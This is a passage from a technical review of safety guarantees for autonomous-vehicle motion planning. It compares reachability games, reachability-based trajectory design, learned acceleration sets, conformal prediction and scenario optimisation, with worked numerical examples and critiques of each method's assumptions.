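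These results show how much caution a correct prediction saves, but they don't cover wrong predictions, because the simulated driver did exactly what the program had predicted. Li and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability, which they get by multiplying the probability of the predicted trajectory by the probability that it belongs to the chosen mode. If both are 95%, the product is about 90%, far below what Koschi and Althoff consider necessary. Each table assumes that the driver stays in one mode for the whole game. When a driver finishes a turn and accelerates, the ego vehicle may already be in a state that the table for the new mode marks as unsafe.

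Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) rely less on exact probabilities in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*. They studied a person walking near a small robot, which has a belief about which of two goals the person is heading for. Their program discards every walking direction whose probability under this belief is below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. It then solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation with only one player to compute where the person could go. The state includes the belief because each step the person takes changes it.

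In one test, the person walked between the two goals towards a third that the robot did not know about. A standard probabilistic predictor assigned too little probability to the path straight ahead, and in simulation the robot collided with the person. The thresholded set included that path, and the robot passed safely. Experiments with a real robot and a real person confirmed this. The predictor only has to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, which is easier than getting the probabilities right. However, the set excludes actions whose predicted probability is below the threshold, and without a second player it does not account for the robot's ability to react later.

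The same program can compute how long a robot needs to recognise someone's behaviour. A robot that started with a 10% belief that a person was walking straight rather than at random needed between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds of observation to reach 90%. If recognising a driver's behaviour took as long, a car at 20 m/s would travel between 64 and 224 m in that time.

More recent driving methods also learn the other driver's limits during the drive. For instance, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, enlarge the set of expected accelerations whenever they observe an acceleration outside it. However, they use this set to compute forward reachable sets, not to solve a game.

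Without any prediction, traffic rules could limit the moves the game has to consider, but rules about lanes and priority depend on where the cars are on the road, which relative coordinates omit. Including those positions would require more state variables, and the method can handle very few.

### A grid that grows too fast

Every additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Leung and colleagues used 13 values for each of the two relative positions and nine for each of the other five variables, or about 10 million points in total. Solving the equation on this grid took around 70 hours. The grid was still coarse, with neighbouring points 2.5 m apart along the road, 0.8 m across it and 1.4 m/s in speed, while the filter's threshold was 5 cm. The program interpolates between the points, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors may have contributed to the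 negative values.

Modeling the delays in steering would require up to two more variables. Adding both, at nine values each, would increase the grid to about 800 million points. A third car would add four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed) and multiply the size of the original grid by more than 13,000.

Researchers therefore usually solve the game for one pair of cars at a time, but avoiding one danger can lead a car into another. Li and colleagues used separate tables for the other car and for the kerb. Each table was correct for its own danger, but neither included the route. In one T-junction case, the ego vehicle avoided an oncoming car by driving up to the kerb. The kerb filter then took over and forced it to keep going in the same direction, until it was 16.7 m from its path and could no longer find a way back.

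Gould and colleagues add that solving the equation in advance requires already knowing the environment. Their interval-based planner avoids this requirement, and they report results similar to those of a planner based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

A neural network that estimates the value from a state and a time can replace the grid. During training, a program picks random states and times and adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at those points. The memory needed depends on the size of the network instead of growing exponentially with the number of variables, so researchers can include more cars or a better model of the steering.

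Using the network gives up the guarantee, because a small average error during training does not limit the error at any particular state. If the true value is −0.3 m and the network overestimates it by 0.5 m, the filter receives +0.2 m and does not intervene.

Testing can restore part of the guarantee. If researchers draw 4,603 random states that the network rates as safe, simulate the game from each and find no collision, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such states lead to a collision against the simulated opponent. This bound applies to randomly drawn states, but an opponent in the game may steer towards the states where the network is wrong. The simulated opponent must also be as dangerous as the worst real one, which is hard to ensure if its moves come from the same network. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed verifiable learned safety sets as an open challenge.

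### Precomputing only the ego vehicle's manoeuvres

Much of the computation in the game comes from modelling the other driver. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, leave out other road users and precompute only what the robot can do. Their method, reachability-based trajectory design, describes each possible plan by a few parameters, such as a target speed and a sideways shift. Before the drive, a program computes where the robot could end up when following any of these plans, allowing for tracking error. During the drive, the planner rules out the parameters that could lead the robot into an obstacle, and an optimiser chooses the best of the rest.

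Every plan ends with a fail-safe manoeuvre to fall back on, as in Pek and Althoff's method. Kousik and colleagues tested this approach on a Segway robot at up to 1.25 m/s and a small car-like robot at 1.5 m/s, both among stationary boxes. They report that it remained safe in thousands of simulations and dozens of demonstrations.

To avoid moving obstacles, a robot needs a prediction of their motion. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) separates predicting the surroundings from responding to the prediction, and solves only the second problem. The robot can therefore still crash if it responds perfectly to a wrong prediction.

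The early versions represented the reachable sets by polynomials, which required too much computation for a detailed vehicle model. They therefore used a simpler model, on the assumption that it bounded the real vehicle's behaviour. In *REFINE*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022) avoid this assumption. They first design a controller that cancels much of the nonlinearity in the car's response, even if the model is somewhat wrong. The controlled car then behaves almost linearly, so zonotopes enclose its motion tightly. Each plan is a change of speed, direction or lane, followed by braking to a stop. The program divides the plани' parameters into small cells and computes the zonotopes for each cell in advance. It includes the parameters in the state, so during the drive it can pick out the part of a zonotope that belongs to a single plan.

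Liu and colleagues guarantee that the ego vehicle is never at fault, by which they mean that it is stationary in any collision (passive safety). They note that a stricter definition could require leaving other drivers enough time to stop.

They compared REFINE with other planners in 1,000 simulated scenarios on a three-lane motorway, each 1 km long with up to 24 moving and five stationary vehicles:

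| Method | Reached the end | Stopped | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE, time steps of 0.01 s | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Trajectory design with polynomial sets | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Large library of fixed manoeuvres | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | 68% | 3% | 29% |

The last method optimises the controls directly, without reachable sets. It checks for collisions only at separate instants and doesn't have to end each plan with a stop, which probably explains most of its crashes. All the methods based on reachable sets avoided crashes, so REFINE's advantage over the others is that it stops less often.

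The simulation was lenient in two ways. The other vehicles never changed lane or speed, which made them easy to predict, and each scenario ended as soon as the ego vehicle stopped. Since the other traffic didn't brake, a car approaching from behind in the same lane would have hit the stopped ego vehicle, but every stop counted as safe.

The guarantee also requires the ego vehicle to detect every obstacle, including oncoming ones, that could reach it before the plan ends. In the simulation, the ego vehicle travels at up to 30 m/s and others at up to 25 m/s. With three seconds allowed for planning and about nine for a change of speed followed by a stop, the ego vehicle needs a detection range of roughly 660 m at those top speeds.

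Liu and colleagues also tested REFINE on a one-tenth-scale car in seven indoor trials among cardboard cubes. In one trial, people threw cubes into the car's path at least 5 m ahead. The car either completed its task or stopped before reaching an obstacle. The researchers set the bounds on the model's error to the largest errors in their recorded data. These bounds have a firmer basis than ones chosen by judgement, but the error could still exceed them on a slippery floor.

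## The data-driven view: fit the set to how people actually drive

Li and colleagues made the collision game less pessimistic by limiting the other driver to accelerations found in recorded traffic. The same idea makes forward reachable sets much smaller, because people rarely drive at the limits of physics and the law. *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that could brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² but whose driver stays within 2 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, using the driver's limit shrinks its range of possible positions after three seconds from 71 m to 18 m. If the driver can also steer, the disc of reachable positions has a radius of 9 m instead of 36 m, and a sixteenth of the area.

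A set based on traffic law has to allow for an emergency stop by any car at any moment. Researchers who take the data-driven view exclude such rare manoeuvres and accept that a car will sometimes move outside the set. Ideally they know how often this happens, but only some of the methods below provide this rate.

### Learning one driver's limits on the road

Zhou and colleagues use no training data. Their planner watches the other vehicle and works out its acceleration from the change in velocity between two measurements. It then looks for a small set that contains every acceleration $u_1, \dots, u_n$ seen so far. The starting point is the set of physically possible accelerations, a polygon $\{u : Hu \le \mathbf{1}\}$ in which each row of $H$ describes one edge. The planner shifts a copy of this polygon by a vector $y$ and pulls each edge $j$ inwards by its own factor $\theta_j$:

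$$\hat{U} = \{\, y + w : Hw \le \theta \,\}.$$

To find the best shift and factors, it solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \theta_j + \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(u_i - y) \le \theta \text{ for all } i, \quad Hy \le (1-\rho)\mathbf{1}, \quad 0 \le \theta \le \rho\mathbf{1}, \quad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

The first condition keeps all observed accelerations inside the new set. The others, which use the auxiliary number $\rho$, keep the new set within the physical limits. The problem is linear, so a standard solver solves it in milliseconds. The convex hull of the observations would fit more tightly, but for 500 observations it had 42 corners, and propagating it took 23 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the set learned from a square.

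On a straight road, the fitted set is the interval between the lowest and highest acceleration observed. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its acceleration has so far stayed between −1 and 2 m/s², the planner predicts that in three seconds it will be between 55.5 and 69 m ahead of its current position.

The planner can keep all past accelerations or only the latest ones. Zhou and colleagues simulated a driver who was calm for 50 time steps and then became aggressive. Both versions enlarged the set within one step. By step 100, the version that kept only the last 30 steps had discarded the calm phase, while the other still included it. Keeping only recent data tracks changes in the driver's behavior better, but it would also discard a single hard swerve within a few seconds.

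For the main test, they simulated two small car-like robots whose paths crossed in a confined area. The other robot had priority and ignored the ego vehicle. Over 300 random starting states, they compared their planner with one that assumed the full physical limits and one that assumed constant velocity:

| Planner | No collision, 2.5 s horizon | No collision, 2 s horizon | Reached target in time, 2.5 s horizon | Reached target in time, 2 s horizon |
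|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Physical limits | 98.3% | 100% | 65.1% | 80% |
| Constant velocity | 40.3% | 30.7% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns count only runs without a collision. The planner with physical limits crashed because the predicted occupancy filled so much of the area that the ego vehicle ran into the boundary. A set that is too large can therefore make a planner unsafe as well as slow, at least if the planner has no verified fallback. Constant velocity is a weak baseline in this test. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the other robot starts from rest, so the constant-velocity model predicts that it will stay still.

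With no collisions in 300 runs, the true collision rate for such encounters is probably below 1%. That is encouraging for a method that starts with no knowledge of the other robot, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is no guarantee. Some sample trajectories from a more realistic vehicle model left the occupancy they had predicted, and they credit frequent replanning for the good results. The learned set has been proven to come close to the true one given enough observations, but the proof requires the driver to pick each acceleration independently from a range that never changes. Real drivers don't pick accelerations independently, since they brake for a reason and for seconds at a time.

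Replanning is not always enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle follows the car from above at the same speed, with a gap of 5 m. Since the car has never braked harder than 1 m/s², the gap should shrink by at most 4.5 m in three seconds, and a plan to hold speed passes the safety check. Then the car brakes at 8 m/s². The planner enlarges the set as soon as it measures this. But if the ego vehicle brakes equally hard half a second later, it hits the car, because it would have needed a gap of 10 m to avoid the collision. The calmer a driver has been, the smaller the gap the planner allows. For a driver who has held a constant velocity, the learned set is a single point, and the method is the same as the constant-velocity prediction that did so badly in the table.

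Zhou and colleagues also tested the planner on two model cars that approached each other head-on, overtook and avoided each other at up to 0.7 m/s. They made the other car wobble by oscillating its front wheels. The learned set stopped growing after about four seconds, and the cars did not collide. The wobble made the driving harder to predict, but it also revealed the car's range of accelerations early, which calm driving would not do.

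### A second trajectory for surprises

Yang and colleagues combine a learned set with a fallback. They enclose the observed accelerations in the smallest possible ellipse and recompute it only when a new acceleration falls outside it, because constant small changes to the set would make the ride jerky. The ellipse starts very small, at ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it.

In each cycle, their planner jointly optimises two four-second trajectories. The nominal trajectory avoids the other cars' most likely motion, which they assume is at constant velocity. The contingency trajectory avoids the reachable sets computed from the learned ellipses. The two must be identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the ego vehicle can pursue the efficient plan while the cautious one stays available. Pek and Althoff's safety layer also provides a fallback, but adds it after the planner has finished.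 Here the need for a fallback influences the part of the plan the car is about to drive.

To keep the contingency trajectory outside an ellipse, let $d_k$ be the ego vehicle's distance from the centre at step $k$, scaled so that $d_k = 1$ on the edge. The planner requires

$$d_{k+1} - 1 \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)(d_k - 1), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the value used in the tests, the margin can shrink by up to 80% per step but cannot reach zero. This refinement made little difference in practice, as varying $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 changed the smallest distance to another car by only 4 cm.

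The main test used a scene from recorded motorway traffic. A car in the left-hand lane moves one lane to the right, pauses, and then abruptly continues just as the ego vehicle approaches at 20 m/s. Yang and colleagues ran the scene with 11 different starting distances, three times each:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set, two trajectories | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |
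| Fixed range of ±3 m/s², two trajectories | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Constant velocity, two trajectories | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Learned set, one trajectory | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Constant velocity, one trajectory | 18% | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |

The ego vehicle drove about 3.6 m/s faster with the learned set than with the fixed range, without a collision. But the planner that used the same kind of learned set with only one trajectory was the slowest, so much of the gain seems to come from having two trajectories. The one-trajectory planners also used different optimisation software, which may explain part of the gap.

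Zero collisions in 33 runs of a single scene is weak evidence. Even if the runs were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as 9%. In a second scene, at a junction without traffic lights, an oncoming car suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path. The planner with the learned set got through with 0.55 m of clearance, while both constant-velocity planners crashed. The planner with the fixed range waited until the junction was clear.

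Yang and colleagues prove recursive feasibility only for periods longer than the four-second horizon in which every driver stays inside the learned ellipse. Even a brief departure from the ellipse ends such a period. The proof also assumes a safe state at the end of each plan and $\alpha = 1$. With a starting range of ±0.2 m/s², almost any driver will leave the ellipse soon after the ego vehicle first detects them, and the proof does not cover that moment. Yang and colleagues note that the method becomes compatible with a worst-case analysis if the ellipse initially contains the worst-case accelerations, but the planner would then learn nothing, because the ellipse can only grow.

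Sensor noise matters more here than in a worst-case prediction. Two speed readings taken 0.08 seconds apart, each wrong by 0.1 m/s in opposite directions, can look like an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². The planner filters its measurements to reduce this effect. With ten times the usual noise variance, the planner still avoided collisions, but its mean speed fell to 15.9 m/s, about the same as with the fixed range.

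### Weighting the reachable set by probability

A reachable set treats a gentle lane change and a full swerve alike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, keep the set but attach a probability to each part of it. They divide the other car's possible positions and velocities into cells and list the probabilities of all cells at step $k$ in a vector $p(k)$. Then

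$$p(k+1) = \Phi(k)\,p(k),$$

where the entry $\Phi_{ji}(k)$ is the probability that a car in cell $i$ chooses an acceleration that takes it to cell $j$. Earlier work derived these probabilities from the current state alone and did not cover lane changes. Wang and colleagues obtain them from a neural network that looks at the recent motion of the car and its neighbours. The network estimates how likely the car is to stay in its lane, move left or move right, and gives a normal distribution of accelerations for each case.

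Because the network can be wrong, *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a running check on its accuracy. The method multiplies the network's standard deviations by a factor $\beta$, which can be 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. All five values start out equally likely, and after each new measurement Bayes' rule raises the probability of the values that best explain the driver's latest accelerations.

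Suppose the network predicts an acceleration of 0 along the road with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². If the car then accelerates at 0.2 m/s², belief in $\beta = 1/3$ rises from 20% to 41%, and the probability concentrates around the prediction. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², belief in $\beta = 1/3$ drops to almost zero, the two largest values of $\beta$ together get 81%, and the probability spreads out.

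On 100 recorded lane changes from German motorways, the method with five values of $\beta$ placed an average of 38.6% of the probability where the car actually was two seconds later. The network alone managed 30.5%, and the older method 26.8%. For cars that stayed in their lane, the figures were 52.8%, 45.4% and 43.1%. So the confidence check helps, but even the best version puts most of the probability in the wrong place when a car changes lanes. (The cells were 2 m long and 1 m wide, and neighbouring cells counted as correct.)

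The recordings contain no dangerous situations, so the researchers simulated some. In one, a car at 25 m/s cut in 15 m ahead of an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, and they crashed after about 5 seconds. At 2.4 seconds, the method with the confidence check estimated the collision probability at 20%, compared with 10% for the network alone and 5% for the older method. When the other car drove at 27 m/s, there was no crash, and the estimates peaked at 3% with the confidence check, 16% for the network alone and more than 40% for the older method. With an alarm threshold of 5%, only the method with the confidence check would have avoided a false alarm. These are good results for an alarm system, but the simulated driver changed lanes along a smooth curve, which is probably easier to predict than a real driver's mistake.

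The overall collision probability comes from the formula

$$P_{\text{col}} = 1 - \prod_k \Big(1 - \sum_{i \in H(k)} p_i(k)\Big),$$

where $H(k)$ contains the cells in which the other car would touch the ego vehicle at step $k$. The formula treats the steps as independent, which they are not. If the other driver has a 10% chance of moving into the ego vehicle's path and staying there for five steps, the probability of a collision is 10%, but the formula gives 41%. The error is on the cautious side, but it means that a threshold of 5% does not correspond to a collision rate of 5%.

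Either way, 5% is far above the 10⁻¹⁰ per prediction that Koschi and Althoff consider necessary. Wang and colleagues first consult a precomputed table from the collision game, and use the probabilities only if the table does not mark the current state as safe. Such cases are rare on motorways, but they are the ones in which cars crash.

### Conformal prediction

All of these methods depend on how well a model of the driver fits. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a region around any prediction, sized so that it contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, even if the predictor is poor. It needs past predictions and their actual outcomes, taken from data that wasn't used to train the predictor.

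Each past case gets a score that measures how wrong the prediction was. For a road user's position two seconds ahead, the obvious score is the distance between the predicted position $\hat{p}$ and the true position $p$:

$$s = \|p - \hat{p}\|.$$

Sort the $n$ past scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. For a miss rate of $\delta$, the radius of the region is

$$r = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

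where the brackets mean rounding up. The planner then keeps the ego vehicle out of a disc of radius $r$ around the next predicted position, enlarged by the size of both bodies. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\|p_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{new}}\| \le r\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With 199 past errors and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the radius is the 190th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among all 200 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution and however the predictor works, though a bad predictor makes the radius larger.

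Regions fitted to driving data can be far smaller than reachable sets. Wang and colleagues' network is off by 0.34 m on average after two seconds on the motorway. A 95% radius would perhaps be about a metre, whereas the reachable disc for an acceleration limit of 8 m/s² has a radius of 16 m after the same two seconds.

A plan has to be safe at every time step, though. If all the regions over a 20-step horizon must hold together with 95% probability, the planner can divide the 5% equally and allow each step a miss rate of 0.25%. The rule then gives a finite radius only if $k \le n$, which requires at least 399 past errors for each step. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error ever recorded for that step. The planner can instead score whole trajectories, for example by dividing the error at each step by its typical size and taking the largest result. One score then covers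 the entire horizon, and 199 past trajectories are enough. Several road users at once raise the same problem, and using one score for all of them helps in the same way.

Very small miss rates are impractical. A rate of $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ past errors, so a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ requires about ten billion. If each came from a separate five-second prediction for one road user, collecting them would take almost 1,600 years of observation. The radius would then be the largest of those errors, so the region would probably be close in size to a worst-case set.

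With a 5% miss rate and one prediction every five seconds, the region around a single road user fails about 36 times an hour. Most of these misses are harmless because the ego vehicle is nowhere near where the road user turns up. But the guarantee covers only how often predictions miss, and a larger share of misses will lead to collisions if the planner often drives along the edges of the regions.

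### An average over easy and hard situations

The 95% is an average over all situations in the data, so coverage can be lower in some of them. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) measured how much lower. They predicted how far an ego vehicle with damaged steering or drive motors would stray sideways from its planned path, which is part of the ego vehicle's occupancy, rather than how other road users would move. The simulated vehicle has four wheels that steer and drive independently. The simulations combined 222 road segments from the inner ring road of Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and ten states of damage, for a total of 33,300 drives.

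A neural network predicts a lower and an upper bound for the largest deviation on each drive, and the conformal step then corrects both bounds. The score is the amount by which the true deviation falls outside the predicted interval, and is negative if the deviation lies inside. With 4,000 drives set aside for calibration and a miss rate of 10%, the correction is the 3,601st smallest score. Unlike a fixed radius, the interval is wide for difficult drives and narrow for easy ones.

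In one example, a vehicle with badly damaged front steering has to pass a parked car at 50 km/h, with about 0.75 m to spare on each side. For a gentle lane change at 2.5 m/s², the predicted upper bound on the vehicle's deviation was 0.45 m, and the deviation in simulation was 0.26 m. For an abrupt lane change at 4.5 m/s², the bound was 0.87 m, so the vehicle would rule it out.

On 4,000 test drives, the intervals contained the true deviation 90.8% of the time, slightly above the target. Coverage was 94.3% on nearly straight roads but only 84.8% on more curved ones. The intervals therefore missed the true deviation almost three times as often on the more curved roads, where straying sideways is most likely to matter.

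Calibrating each group separately fixes this. Reuter and colleagues split the calibration drives at a curve radius of about 330 m and computed one correction for each group. The success rates became 90.5% and 90.8%, and the overall rate hardly changed. However, each group needs enough data of its own.

Group-wise calibration also requires knowing in advance which groups matter. Reuter and colleagues found no established method for choosing them, so they compared several statistical measures and settled on curvature after training a number of networks. Within each group, the rate is still an average. Calibration could treat junctions separately from motorways, or cyclists separately from lorries, since the ego vehicle can tell them apart, but it cannot group drivers who are about to run a red light because they look like other drivers until they do.

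Other road users are harder to predict than the ego vehicle's own controller, so the Braunschweig figures are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. Reuter and colleagues point out that conformal methods for predicting road users also rest on assumptions drawn from experts or data.

### When traffic stops resembling the data

The ranking argument requires the new case to come from the same source as the old ones. Errors collected in summer are a poor guide to driving on icy roads, and errors from Munich may not apply in Naples. Reuter and colleagues state that their method supports no claims about situations outside its data, and that nobody can rely on it for real roads without first testing it there.

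The ego vehicle's own driving can also break this condition. Suppose engineers collect prediction errors with a cautious planner that always leaves a 20 m gap when it merges in front of another vehicle. The resulting regions are small, so they allow a new planner to merge with a gap of only 8 m. Drivers behind it now brake or pull out, which they had no reason to do before, so the old errors don't reflect these reactions. Engineers can recalibrate with the new planner, but the new regions change its driving again, and it isn't obvious that this process converges. A worst-case set avoids this problem as long as the reactions are lawful, because it already contains them.

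Adaptive calibration responds to such changes during the drive. Instead of using a fixed miss rate $\delta$, the program adjusts the rate $\delta_t$ that it puts into the quantile rule after every prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the region missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\delta_t$ and enlarges the next region. Each success raises $\delta_t$ a little and shrinks it. Because the adjustments have to balance out over time, the average miss rate approaches $\delta$ even if traffic changes completely. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, it is within one percentage point of 5% after 2,000 predictions, or little more than three minutes at ten predictions a second. This holds without any assumption about how the other drivers behave.

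However, this guarantee applies to the long run and ensures little at any particular moment. With the same numbers, one miss lowers $\delta_t$ from 5% to 0.25%. With only 199 past errors, the rule then gives no finite radius, so the planner has to fall back on physical limits for at least one cycle. In calm traffic, by contrast, 100 successes in a row, which take ten seconds, raise $\delta_t$ to 30%, and the region is then only large enough for 70% of past errors. The region is therefore at its smallest if the driver ahead brakes hard after a calm stretch.

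## The sampling view: plan against many simulated futures

The sampling view relies on many simulated futures. Each one gives every road user a complete motion over the next few seconds. In one future, for instance, the car ahead brakes gently and a cyclist pulls out to pass it. A simulated future therefore links a car's position at one moment to its position at the next, whereas a reachable set shows only where the car could be at each moment.

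Researchers use the word "sampling" for three different things. Drawing random futures for other road users represents uncertainty about what they will do. Training several predictors and comparing their outputs represents uncertainty about the predictor. Drawing candidate plans for the ego vehicle is only a search method and works with any kind of prediction. In *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving*, Khaitan, Lin and Dolan (2020) generate many smooth curves along the lane, discard those that overlap a predicted obstacle at the same moment, and rank the rest by criteria such as comfort and distance from obstacles, but they predict other vehicles with reachable sets for the first half second and a single path after that. The rest of this section covers the first two meanings.

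A planner can draw futures from any program that turns the current traffic into a possible continuation, including a neural network or a detailed simulator whose equations can't be propagated as a set. Likely futures are drawn more often, so they automatically carry more weight. If the simulator moves all road users together, the futures also include their interactions. For example, a following car slows down when its leader does. Koschi and Althoff needed a special rule to trim the follower's set in this case.

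That last benefit depends on the simulator. Zheng and colleagues point out that LookOut, a 2021 planner that samples several futures, assumes that other road users follow fixed forecasts whatever the ego vehicle does. Nobody makes room for a merging car in these futures, so a merge can look more dangerous than it is.

### Counting collisions

The simplest use of sampled futures is to estimate how likely a plan is to end in a collision. Althoff and Mergel, in *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*, describe the usual Monte Carlo method:

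1. Draw a starting state and a sequence of accelerations at random for each road user.
2. Simulate the motion that follows from them.
3. Count the futures in which the planned trajectory leads to a collision.

If $I(\omega_i)$ is 1 when future $\omega_i$ contains a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ futures and its typical error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(\omega_i), \qquad \text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

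where $p$ is the true probability. For a true probability of 5%, the error is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 futures and 0.7 with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many futures. The formula doesn't contain the number of road users or state variables, so a third car makes each simulation slower but does not multiply the number of simulations, as it would multiply the grid in the collision game.

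Wang and colleagues treat successive time steps as independent, which introduces an error. Sampling also avoids this error, because it counts each simulated future once, no matter how long the cars overlap in it.

Althoff and Mergel tested the method on an ego vehicle driving at 20 m/s towards a car 20 to 25 m ahead, initially travelling at 15 to 17 m/s. Collision probabilities estimated from 1,000 futures, and even from 100, were close to a reference computed from 100,000. On a single-core processor of the time, 100 futures took 0.07 s and 1,000 took 0.32 s, using a formula for the car's motion instead of step-by-step simulation. Dividing the road into cells was a slower and less accurate way to estimate the collision probability. But a fine grid of cells was more accurate than 10,000 simulations at predicting where the other car might be. Each of the 320 cells along the road receives only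 a small share of the simulations, while the collision probability uses all of them.

The estimate depends heavily on how the program draws accelerations. Suppose every value between −4 and 4 m/s² is equally likely. If each simulated driver keeps one acceleration for three seconds, the driver brakes harder than 3 m/s² throughout in one future in eight. If the program instead draws a new acceleration from the same range every half second, independently of the last, this happens in only one future in 8⁶ = 262,144, so the planner will almost never be tested against a driver who keeps braking that hard.

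Althoff and Mergel found a similar weakness in earlier work on road safety, where programs drew accelerations independently and then gave more weight to plausible sequences. Successive accelerations remained almost unrelated, but real drivers change their acceleration slowly. A Markov chain, in which each acceleration depends on the previous one, produced more realistic sequences. The researchers judged realism by general observations about traffic and left a comparison with measured driving for later, so their test shows how accurately sampling evaluates a driver model but not how accurate the model is.

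### How many futures a plan must satisfy

Counting collisions evaluates an existing plan, whereas scenario optimisation uses the sampled futures to find a plan and bounds how often that plan can fail in futures outside the sample. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) explains the method for engineering problems in general.

Let the vector $z$ contain the $d$ numbers that define a plan, such as the accelerations in ten successive time steps. Let $g(z,\omega) \le 0$ mean that the plan is safe in future $\omega$. Requiring safety in every possible future would give infinitely many conditions. The scenario approach draws $N$ futures and solves

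$$\text{minimise } c(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(z,\omega_i) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the plan. The number of futures needed is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable probability that the plan is unsafe in a new future.
- $\beta$ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the plan exceeds this limit.
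- $d$ is the number of decision variables.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 10$, the formula gives 953 futures. Lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-12}$ adds only 553 more, because $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of futures. The formula is a simpler, looser version of a condition that Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed to be exact for one class of problems. With the original values, that condition requires 643 futures.

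The number of decision variables matters because at most $d$ of the sampled futures determine the plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. If we draw $N+1$ futures and set one aside at random, the plan computed from the rest can be unsafe in that future only if it is one of the $d$ that would determine the plan computed from all $N+1$. The probability of this is at most $d/(N+1)$, or about 1% with ten variables and 953 futures. The guaranteed 5% is higher because it has to hold for almost every set of 953 sampled futures, not just on average.

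Following another car fits this framework well because the ego vehicle's position is a linear function of its ten accelerations. Each simulated future of the car ahead therefore adds one linear constraint per time step (stay behind this position). The resulting plan stays behind the car ahead in at least 95% of futures. This does not imply a 5% collision rate, because the ego vehicle will replan long before it has carried out all ten accelerations.

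The bound requires a convex problem, meaning that any mixture of two safe plans must also be safe. Passing an obstacle violates this condition because the average of a path to its left and a path to its right goes through it. Pek and Althoff avoided a similar difficulty by planning the motion along the road first. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the scenario theory to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from an optimiser.

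*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) calculates the limit on the risk after the plan is chosen. The program finds the smallest number $k$ of sampled futures that would have produced the same plan by themselves, and computes the limit from $k$ and $N$. With $N = 1{,}000$ futures and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the plan is unsafe in at most 2.9% of new futures if $k$ is 5, and in at most 3.8% if $k$ is 10. The rule for choosing a plan must not depend on the order of the futures. When a new future is added, the rule must keep the plan if the future is compatible with it and change the plan otherwise.

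The 2026 paper also covers requirements that were not used in planning, without needing additional test data. Suppose five futures determine a plan that avoids collisions, and an engineer then wants to know how often the gap will shrink below 2 m. If this happens in 30 of the 1,000 sampled futures, $k$ is at most 35 for the combined requirement, and the gap falls below 2 m in at most 7.7% of new futures.

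All these results also require the futures to be independent samples from the distribution that governs real traffic. The planner can sample from this distribution without knowing it explicitly. But planners normally sample from a simulator, so the 5% applies to simulated futures. If real drivers brake hard more often than simulated ones, the true figure can be higher by any amount. Recordings of real traffic remove the need for a simulator, but, as with conformal prediction, the recorded situations may differ from the one the vehicle is in.

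### When several networks disagree

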